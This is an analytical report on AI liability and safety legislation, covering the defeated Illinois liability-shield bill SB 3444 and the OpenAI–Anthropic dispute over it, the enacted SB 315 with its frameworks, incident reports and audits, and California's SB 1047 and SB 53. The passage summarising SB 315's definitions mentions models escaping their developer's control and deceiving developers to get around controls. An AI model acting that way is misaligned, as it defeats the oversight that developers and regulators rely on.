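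Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, argued for stronger regulation. He told the senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide, and that AI had reportedly helped with several recent cyberattacks. He also said that at least three leading developers had disclosed, in their own safety evaluations, that their models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. This last point is the most relevant to SB 3444, which would have made developers harder to sue if such weapons caused a disaster. The bill would not have affected the suicide cases, because its shield applied only to much larger harms.

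Other bills on the agenda, from both parties, would have made AI companies easier to sue, whereas Cunningham's would have limited their liability. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, wanted to hold companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm. Senator Rachel Ventura, a Democrat, proposed to define AI as a product, which would help plaintiffs bring product liability claims. The software industry's trade group objected that a product framework was a poor fit for a constantly changing technology and that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment.

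### The first week of criticism

*Wired* presented OpenAI's support as a change of strategy. Until then the company had mostly opposed bills that might make developers liable, and several policy experts told the magazine that SB 3444 went further than anything OpenAI had supported before. Tolomia covered the story for the business site Quartz by the next day, and that morning Miller reprinted part of it on Capitol Fax, a news site about Illinois politics.

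The readers who commented there were mostly hostile. One asked why anyone would give a company immunity for future catastrophes and took the request as a warning about the technology. Another had first heard of the bill on Reddit and was disappointed in Cunningham. A third wrongly thought the bill would stop people from suing OpenAI over sexual images made with its tools; such images are not a "critical harm" under the bill. These few comments don't measure public opinion, but they show that the story had reached people who follow the legislature.

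Anthropic came out against the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates, because the shield covered only certain catastrophes and did not protect reckless companies. But the bill would have protected Anthropic too, which makes its opposition more credible than a competitor's usual complaint.

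Anthropic also had something to gain from opposing the shield, because it sells itself partly on its reputation for caution. It risked little by doing so if the bill was going to fail anyway. Munis describes the dispute as part of a continuing feud between the two developers over safety and regulation.

According to Particle News' *Anthropic challenges OpenAI-backed Illinois bill to limit AI liability*, Anthropic testified for an alternative, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. Munis adds that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Legislators were therefore choosing between two bills, each backed by a leading AI company, and could reject OpenAI's without appearing to reject the industry.

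Particle News also reports that Governor JB Pritzker's office signaled opposition to giving big technology companies a full shield. Pritzker could veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a three-fifths vote in each chamber. His office's objection did not rule out a partial shield, such as a damages cap or a shield with stricter conditions.

On April 14, *Politico* reported an email in which Cunningham said the bill might change before a vote and that "sweeping liability relief" was highly unlikely to remain in the final version. In the same remarks, reproduced in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), he wrote that Illinois had long held corporations responsible for negligence and would treat the AI industry the same way. Yet the main purpose of the bill he had presented five days earlier was to excuse developers from liability for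 negligence in certain catastrophes.

His email doesn't show whether he changed his mind under pressure or had always expected to give up the shield in negotiations. Either way, OpenAI's principal ally in the legislature had stopped publicly defending the shield a month before the company disowned it.

### OpenAI's disavowal

During the week of May 11 Niedermeyer sent the Senate written testimony, which the AI publication Transformer obtained. As quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". (She meant the liability shield, not the clauses that accepted European, federal or out-of-state rules.)

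Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill for the sake of coordination, that it had been "silent on the provision" about liability, and that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

The same week, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a bill that grew out of SB 3261 and required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why in a statement to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*. She said OpenAI ultimately wanted national standards, but that without federal action, laws such as those in Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach".

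Niedermeyer had made a similar argument for SB 3444 in April. OpenAI could use it for both bills because a common standard does not depend on a liability shield. The company's continued use of the argument suggests that its interest in common standards was more than a pretext for seeking the shield.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. Transformer called the endorsement a stark departure from OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and said it appeared to be the first time the company had backed compulsory outside audits in a state bill.

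### Had OpenAI been silent about the shield?

Some evidence supports Niedermeyer's account. In the parts of her April testimony that the press reported, she discussed the patchwork of state rules and did not mention lawsuits. In an emailed statement that month, OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice discussed reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and did not mention liability either.

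OpenAI had sought recognition for other governments' rules before. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a safety bill. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post by nomadsvagabonds, Lehane argued that developers who complied with emerging federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from California's regulations. nomadsvagabonds condemns this as regulatory arbitrage, an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator. The request resembles the clauses of SB 3444 that accepted European rules or a federal agreement, and OpenAI may well have wanted those clauses most.

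The rest of the evidence counts against the company. Radice's statement began, "We support approaches like this because they focus on what matters most". SB 3444's approach was to offer a liability shield in exchange for published safety documents, and *Wired* had asked about OpenAI's support while reporting on that shield. Because the statement endorsed the approach without reservation, it also endorsed the shield.

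OpenAI then had at least two more chances to correct the record. In the *Politico* story of April 14, its spokesperson said the company would work toward a consistent framework with penalties like those in California and New York. Three days later, Munis quoted another statement, which praised transparency and risk reduction and mentioned the company's work with legislators in those states. Both articles were about the liability shield, and OpenAI did not disown it in either. If critics had misunderstood the company's position, OpenAI could have said so in one sentence in April.

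The two later statements put more weight than Radice's on penalties and other states' laws, and less on the merits of SB 3444. OpenAI may have been preparing to reverse its position within a week of the hearing, but it did not say so plainly for another month.

Cunningham's description of the bill as OpenAI's initiative is even harder to reconcile with the company's silence on the liability shield. A company that joins a broad coalition behind a long bill can plausibly say it had no view on one clause, but SB 3444 was short and built around the shield. An organization that asks a senator to file such a bill has taken a position on its main provision, even if its witness never mentions it.

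A reader commenting on Transformer's article made much the same point, objecting that OpenAI had testified for a bill containing a shield and now presented its silence as neutrality. The company also had a history of disputes with AI safety advocates over its lobbying. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small policy nonprofit Encode, publicly accused it of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). That accusation isn't evidence of what OpenAI did in Illinois, but it gave advocates a reason to doubt the company's explanation.

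The claim of silence is misleading about OpenAI's position, even though it is literally consistent with what the company's representatives are known to have said about liability.

A Capitol Fax reader, commenting on Miller's post about the disavowal, suggested that technology magazines did not understand the practice of filing a bill with best-case language to leave room for negotiation. That would explain Cunningham's prediction that the shield would not survive intact, but it conflicts with OpenAI's account. A company using that tactic would want at least part of what it asked for, and Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI did not support the shield at all.

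### The policy groups

Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified against SB 3444 on April 9. *Wired* quoted him that day as saying the bill had a slim chance of passing because of Illinois's reputation for regulating technology aggressively. He also gave the magazine a poll by his group in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

Much of the evidence about the bill's prospects came from a single organization that wanted it to fail. Because other outlets repeated both the forecast and the poll, readers of several articles might have thought that independent observers agreed. Wisor's forecast may still have been right. Munis reported a week later that experts considered the bill unlikely to pass, although by then Cunningham had already said that the shield would probably be removed.

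The Secure AI Project was also promoting another bill, SB 315, which it had supported since the first version in February, according to Transformer. When senators began looking for a compromise, they already had a text that safety advocates and Anthropic liked. Having this alternative may have mattered more than the criticism of SB 3444, since legislators who want to act on AI can drop a bad bill more easily if they have another to pass.

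Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI criticized the bill in the press. In the *Politico* story, he supported compulsory insurance, which gave legislators a way to address developers' fear of ruin while preserving victims' claims. He also gave journalists a memorable line with his "worst state AI bill" remark. Capitol Fax reprinted it on May 15, after OpenAI had reversed course, but the remark was older, and Transformer cites it as part of the outrage that followed OpenAI's endorsement.

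### From SB 3444 to SB 315

According to Moore, the negotiations that produced SB 315 followed two long hearings in April and involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield. James Hartmann, who represented Anthropic, told the Senate Executive Committee that his client supported the resulting bill. Edly-Allen said she had moved from her earlier bill to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but she did not say whose they were.

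Both companies compromised. OpenAI endorsed a bill that required audits and lacked SB 3444's broad liability shield. Anthropic accepted the bill without the child protection plan it had supported, which remained in a separate House bill. In return, they got a law similar to those in California and New York. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* states that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to seek a de facto national standard of this kind.

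Cunningham had come to describe his aim in the same terms. He told Capitol News Illinois in May that legislators had modeled their bills on the California and New York laws to create a "de facto national standard", and that they felt they had to act because so little was happening in Washington. SB 315 gave him and OpenAI the coordination they said they wanted from SB 3444, without the part that had attracted the criticism.

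The Senate passed SB 315 in the same week that it returned SB 3444 to Assignments, the committee Senate leaders use to route bills. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Nothing has happened to SB 3444 since May 22, but it formally remains pending until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### Why the shield failed

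The failure of the liability shield and OpenAI's decision to disown it need separate explanations. Publicity best explains OpenAI's decision. The company had backed the bill without reservation when *Wired* asked about it, and Niedermeyer's later testimony was expressly a response to how people had understood that support. If nobody had complained, OpenAI would also have had no visible reason to disavow the shield, since it could have said nothing and let the bill expire in committee.

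The wider politics of AI may have contributed to OpenAI's reversal. In the same week, the company distanced itself from Leading the Future, a super PAC active in AI policy, and supported creating an international body to govern AI. Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes more, or that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". Both explanations could be true, and under either, public criticism of more than the Illinois bill may have influenced OpenAI.

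The case that publicity killed the shield itself is weaker, because the shield probably had poor odds from the start. Illinois had passed one of the country's first strong biometric privacy laws in 2008 and had restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025. Senators in both parties were proposing more liability for AI companies. Wisor had also called the bill's chances slim in the article that started the outcry, so the outcry could not have influenced his forecast. But a Democratic subcommittee chair had agreed to sponsor the bill and OpenAI had sent a witness, which they probably would not have done if they had considered the effort hopeless.

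Governor Pritzker's opposition would probably have been enough to stop a full shield, since a Democratic sponsor had little reason to work for months on a provision that a Democratic governor did not want. But his office objected only after the bill had become a national story. Without that coverage, it might still have objected when the bill was close to passing, or it might have paid less attention to one obscure proposal among dozens.

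Anthropic's opposition weakened OpenAI's best argument, that the bill would bring consistent rules to the industry, because another leading developer now rejected it. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 also helped to produce a substitute. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's opposition influenced Cunningham's retreat. PPC Land's timeline dates that opposition to April 9, but Munis, who had a statement from the company, wrote on April 17 that it had announced its position that week. The announcement and Cunningham's email to *Politico* therefore came within a few days of each other, and Anthropic's lobbyists may have spoken to him earlier.

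The main effect of the publicity may have been to rule out a compromise. In mid-April both Cunningham and the governor's office had rejected only sweeping protection, so negotiators could still have considered a smaller concession, such as a presumption of reasonable care for developers that passed an audit. After newspapers described SB 3444 as a license for mass casualties, any limit on liability would have been harder to defend, and OpenAI could not easily ask for one after disavowing the bill's liability protection. It is not publicly known whether anyone proposed such a concession.

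## Illinois SB 315: the law passed in its place

SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to do much of what SB 3444 would have made a condition of liability protection, but it contains no liability shield. It also requires a yearly outside audit and preserves injured people's existing claims. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its most demanding requirements begin a year later.

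### What developers must do

The act applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (counting affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, which resembles the critical harms of SB 3444. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

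From 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In the framework, the developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights, and manages models that it uses only internally. As in SB 3444, the list sets no minimum standard. For example, a developer must explain how it reviews risks before a release, but that review could be lax.

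A developer must report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). But the definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. An incident can count without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

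The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

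Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and the publicity might hurt a company more than the fine. These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

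### The annual audit

Beginning in 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. California and New York do not require yearly audits. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

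The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general may also get only a redacted version.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate that it works. The audit shows this only in a limited sense, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said at the signing that a developer could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

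Vague promises are a related problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the phrase "may also solicit external expert input" from a published framework. No auditor could find that such a promise had been broken.

### What the act does to lawsuits

Under Section 25, the act creates no private right of action for violations, such as a missing framework or a skipped audit. Without that provision, a plaintiff could have asked a court to infer such a right, as courts sometimes do.

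Under Section 30, the act's duties add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The families of the 150 pathogen victims would therefore keep their negligence claim, which SB 3444 could have defeated.

The operative sections don't address whether plaintiffs or developers can use frameworks and audits as evidence, so the ordinary rules apply. In Illinois, violating a statute meant to protect life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence, which can establish carelessness unless the defendant rebuts it. The plaintiff must belong to the group the statute protects, have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, and show that the violation caused her injury.

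Suppose the developer in the poisoned-water example had promised in its framework to test whether its model would help with chemical weapons, and then skipped the test. The woman who fell ill could argue that this violated the act, which requires the developer to comply with its framework. The developer would probably reply that the legislature had ruled out private suits. That reply looks weak, since she would be suing for negligence, which Section 30 preserves. The developer could also argue that SB 315 is a disclosure law and sets no standard of care. That argument is stronger against someone complaining about a late report than against someone injured because of a skipped safeguard. No court has considered either argument.

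Even if a judge rejected her argument about the statute, the framework would still help her. Juries can generally consider a company's departure from its own safety rules, although those rules don't define reasonable care by themselves. An audit that found the skipped test would also help if she could overcome hearsay objections to the auditor's report.

A clean audit would help the developer, but not decisively. Courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as some evidence of care, and SB 315 doesn't make compliance a defense or even create a presumption of care. The plaintiff could reply that the auditor never asked whether the promised precautions were sufficient.

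The act also exempts the state's copies of incident reports and unredacted audits from public-records requests. The exemption doesn't mention discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents, and a developer must keep the unredacted audit for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Fear of creating evidence may still discourage developers from recording dangers, but large developers will have to create some of these records anyway.

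The act contains a safe harbor. If the state designates a federal standard as equivalent, a developer that meets it counts as complying with SB 315. This protects the developer from the attorney general's penalties but not from victims' claims, whereas SB 3444 would have given developers a liability shield for complying with other governments' rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

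### What SB 3261 would have done about children

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, on February 3, 2026, the day before Cunningham filed SB 3444. Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the House counterpart of SB 3261, HB 4705, which Anthropic supported. The Senate bill does not make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, although press coverage described it as doing so.

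The bill used those harms to define a "child safety risk", which companies would have had to plan for. A large chatbot provider would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan, summarize its risk assessments, and report any resulting death or bodily injury of a minor to the attorney general within 15 days. A provider counted as large if it had at least $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users that was likely to attract minors. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, or $1 million from a large frontier developer.

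Harming a child would not itself have violated the bill. The bill neither created nor denied a private right of action, so parents would have gained no new claim for damages, though they could still have sued under ordinary tort law, as they can now. The definition of child safety risk also covered only chatbots that a frontier developer ran on its own model, so a chatbot company that had never trained a frontier model arguably had no such risk to plan for.

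### What else the negotiators dropped

The negotiators also weakened the second part of SB 3261, on catastrophic risk, though this attracted less attention than the loss of the child protection plan. The bill would have barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also have required their safety plans to be good enough to prevent such a risk if the companies carried them out. SB 315 omits both provisions.

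| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Optional, in exchange for the shield | Compulsory, and adequate to prevent unreasonable risk | Compulsory, with no minimum standard |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Child protection plan | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty on large developers | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
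| Negligence suits over catastrophes | Barred if the developer qualifies | Not mentioned | Expressly preserved |

The audits in SB 315 also differ from those in SB 3261. Under SB 3261, an auditor would have identified passages in a plan that were too unclear to check, which would have discouraged the kind of wording that NYU Stern criticizes. The auditor would also have judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable, and the attorney general could have read the full report. SB 3261 would also have required developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone.

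SB 315 is stricter in some respects. It shortens the general reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, triples the maximum penalty for repeat violations, and has more detailed rules on auditors' independence. Some of its structure came from SB 3312, another Edly-Allen bill, which the Illinois General Assembly lists as the *AI Safety Measures Act*. That bill already used the term "frontier AI framework" and assigned incident reports to the emergency management agency.

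On May 11, Edly-Allen replaced everything after the opening clause of SB 315, an existing bill, with the new text. This first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), started audits in 2027 and let the attorney general see them with only the redactions that federal law required. Her second amendment, filed on May 19, added a sentence about private rights of action, moved the audits to 2028 and allowed wider redactions. It also replaced a search for any noncompliance with a test of substantial compliance.

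Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that the changes reflected requests from the emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. She doesn't say who requested which clause. She writes that the amendments clarified that the bill created "no civil liability", which is slightly too broad because the act does create liability for civil penalties.

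Edly-Allen did not tell Moore whose "recommendations and red lines" had led her to leave SB 3261. The child protection plan was probably not Anthropic's red line, since the company had supported it. At least one Republican, Senator Sue Rezin, had cosponsored SB 3261. The objections could have come from OpenAI, the trade groups, other legislators or the governor's office, but nobody has publicly claimed responsibility.

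### The fight over audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. Much of the rest of the industry opposed it through trade groups, which objected mainly to its audit requirement. Amy Bos of NetChoice testified that the requirement was an impossible obligation on an unrealistic timeline (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association argued that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. It also wanted Illinois to wait to see how other states' laws worked.

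These objections had some basis. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but it names no body to write such standards for AI safety or accredit the auditors. At a hearing on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job. The second amendment addressed his concern by requiring auditors to be competent and independent. TechNet's Ninia Linero told the committee on May 20 that private firms would still be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

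Didech replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the audits (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The audit's modest scope supports his view, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes much less expertise than deciding whether its model is safe. Auditors also have until 2028 to prepare.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. But the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers. Kudon argued that this much revenue would soon be unremarkable in AI, and that the law might reach companies that build on other developers' models. The second worry is reasonable, because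 the May 19 text had a rule for deciding who counts as the developer of a modified model, and a further amendment deleted it two days later. Even so, a company that adapts someone else's model would have to hire an auditor only if its revenue passed the same threshold.

The bill lost few votes over any of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) records that the Senate Executive Committee approved the second amendment 13–0, with Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, voting in favor. The full Senate passed the bill 52–5, with only Republicans voting against it.

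On May 27, the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress sent legislators a letter asking them to oppose SB 315. The trade group lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The House passed the bill 110–0, and Governor Pritzker announced that evening that he looked forward to signing it. NetChoice (2026) still asked him on June 2 to veto the bill or strike its audit section, and CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, requested a veto on June 5. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

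### Oversight, or a trade?

These events can be read as the leading developers accepting real oversight. The audit requirement is the best evidence for that reading. Outsiders will read documents that companies now keep private, the public will see at least part of what they find, and a developer that refuses an audit can be fined. Industry lobbying had helped remove a similar rule from New York's RAISE Act, so OpenAI and Anthropic were endorsing a requirement that could have been defeated.

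But they gave up little else, because both already published safety frameworks and faced similar laws in California and New York. Transformer takes their endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome, though it still considers the law meaningfully stronger than its predecessors.

The drafts are poor evidence for the more cynical reading that the companies traded a liability shield they could not get for a law that exposed them to no new private suits. That reading cannot be true of Anthropic, which had opposed the shield. It describes OpenAI's position after the negotiations fairly well, but OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on May 13, six days before the sentence denying a private right of action appeared. OpenAI may have had a private assurance, though none has come to light. SB 3261 would not have expressly created a right to sue either, so OpenAI had little to bargain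 away. Section 30 also puts in writing the legal protection for victims that SB 3444 would have removed.

The companies gained more from the loss of SB 3261's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. That ban would have let the attorney general seek a penalty for a reckless or careless release before anyone was hurt. Under SB 315, the attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its promises, misleading the public or failing to report, but not for promising too little. Negligence law can fill that gap only after someone has been injured and can sue.

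Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that legislators had settled for what they thought was politically achievable. He considered the law a positive step but worried that its modest requirements might become the long-term norm. That is more likely because the companies want a common national standard. Each state that copies SB 315 makes a stricter law look like a departure from that standard.

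## California SB 1047 and SB 53: from a liability bill to a transparency law

Illinois modeled much of SB 315 on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, while SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage that risk and follow the practices they publish. In California the companies mostly resisted new duties and penalties, and the fight over SB 3444's liability shield came later.

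### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized its requirements in an analysis of SB 53. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut down the whole system, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Critical harm meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such harm and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as Illinois SB 3261 would have two years later. Outside auditors would have checked compliance,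 and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records.

If a violation of SB 1047 led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought court orders, damages and punitive damages.

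### The duty of care and ordinary negligence

Negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047's central duty was less new than the fight over it suggested. The bill mainly changed who could enforce that duty and when.

In the example of the 150 pathogen victims, killed after a developer skipped a screening test, the families could sue for negligence with or without SB 1047, because the bill neither created a private right of action nor removed their existing claims. Under the bill, the attorney general could also have sued, without waiting for the families to act. If the state had discovered the missing test before anyone was hurt, the families would have had no claim, but the attorney general could have gone to court over an imminent threat.

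The bill might have helped the families indirectly, because California's Evidence Code, much like the Illinois rule described earlier, presumes carelessness when someone breaks a safety law. This presumption would have helped if, for example, the developer had never built the required shutdown mechanism. It would have added little to a claim that the developer broke the duty of reasonable care, since the families would have had to prove carelessness to show that breach.

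The penalties also look small compared with ordinary damages. At the 1 percent risk used in the earlier example, a $10 million penalty would have added only $100,000 to expected damages of $100 million. SB 1047 was therefore only partly a liability bill, because for a company able to pay its victims, the audits, the release ban and the attorney general's power to act early would probably have mattered more than the fines.

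### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener weakened the bill considerably in August 2024. Earlier versions had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which even a careful company might have been unable to do. The amended text required reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law. The amendments also replaced potential criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers, The Verge reported when the bill passed that month.

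Many of these changes followed a letter Anthropic sent Wiener in July, offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that occurred, rather than police their precautions beforehand. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It opposed creating a new agency, the Frontier Model Division.

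The amended text largely met these requests. The attorney general could no longer seek the main penalties unless a violation had hurt someone or created an imminent threat. A court would have considered how good the developer's plan was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the plan compared with those of other companies. The amendments removed the proposed new agency, but a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency would still have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope.

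Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, because the bill would still have let the state act on an imminent threat rather than wait for a catastrophe. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. A week later, The Verge still listed Anthropic among the critics, which was out of date.

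Anthropic's proposal relied heavily on liability. If the state does not supervise precautions, the prospect of paying for a disaster has to motivate developers to take them. The company's opposition to the Illinois shield in 2026 fit this reasoning, because SB 3444 would have removed that prospect without adding much supervision. The proposal also had the weaknesses of liability, since the state could not have fined a developer for a reckless release that happened to do no harm unless the state could show an imminent threat.

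### The campaign and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI also argued that the bill would affect national security. It later made similar arguments in California and Illinois about competitiveness and which government should regulate, and said little about what developers should owe people they injure.

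Google and Meta also objected. Meta let anyone download and modify its models, and according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, people in the open-source community feared that the threat of liability would end such releases. This objection was more specific than OpenAI's. A developer that gives its model away cannot monitor users or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which makes a duty to prevent misuse harder to meet.

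The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, circulated a letter that exaggerated the criminal risk, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The risk came from lying to the state in a sworn certification, and the August amendments removed it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to a 2026 report by the local news site Mission Local.

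The bill's supporters were also varied. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice as sponsors, and labor organizations and some technology companies as supporters. Hollywood figures campaigned for the bill, and both sides published polls. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to sign it, in several cases against their employers' position.

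The bill passed the legislature despite the opposition campaign. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom gave three main reasons for rejecting SB 1047. First, smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict rules to even the basic functions of a large system. Third, he wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

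Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its rules only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Its rules also don't depend on whether a model is used in high-risk settings. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 differed in requiring less of developers, so he was probably more concerned about the burden on an important California industry. His request for better evidence may still have been sincere, since he commissioned a study that SB 53 drew on.

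### The working group

Newsom asked three academics to lead the study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It reasoned that companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their precautions, require them to disclose what they find, and have others check it.

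The report compared AI companies' knowledge to that of tobacco companies, which concealed their findings about lung cancer. It did not endorse a particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

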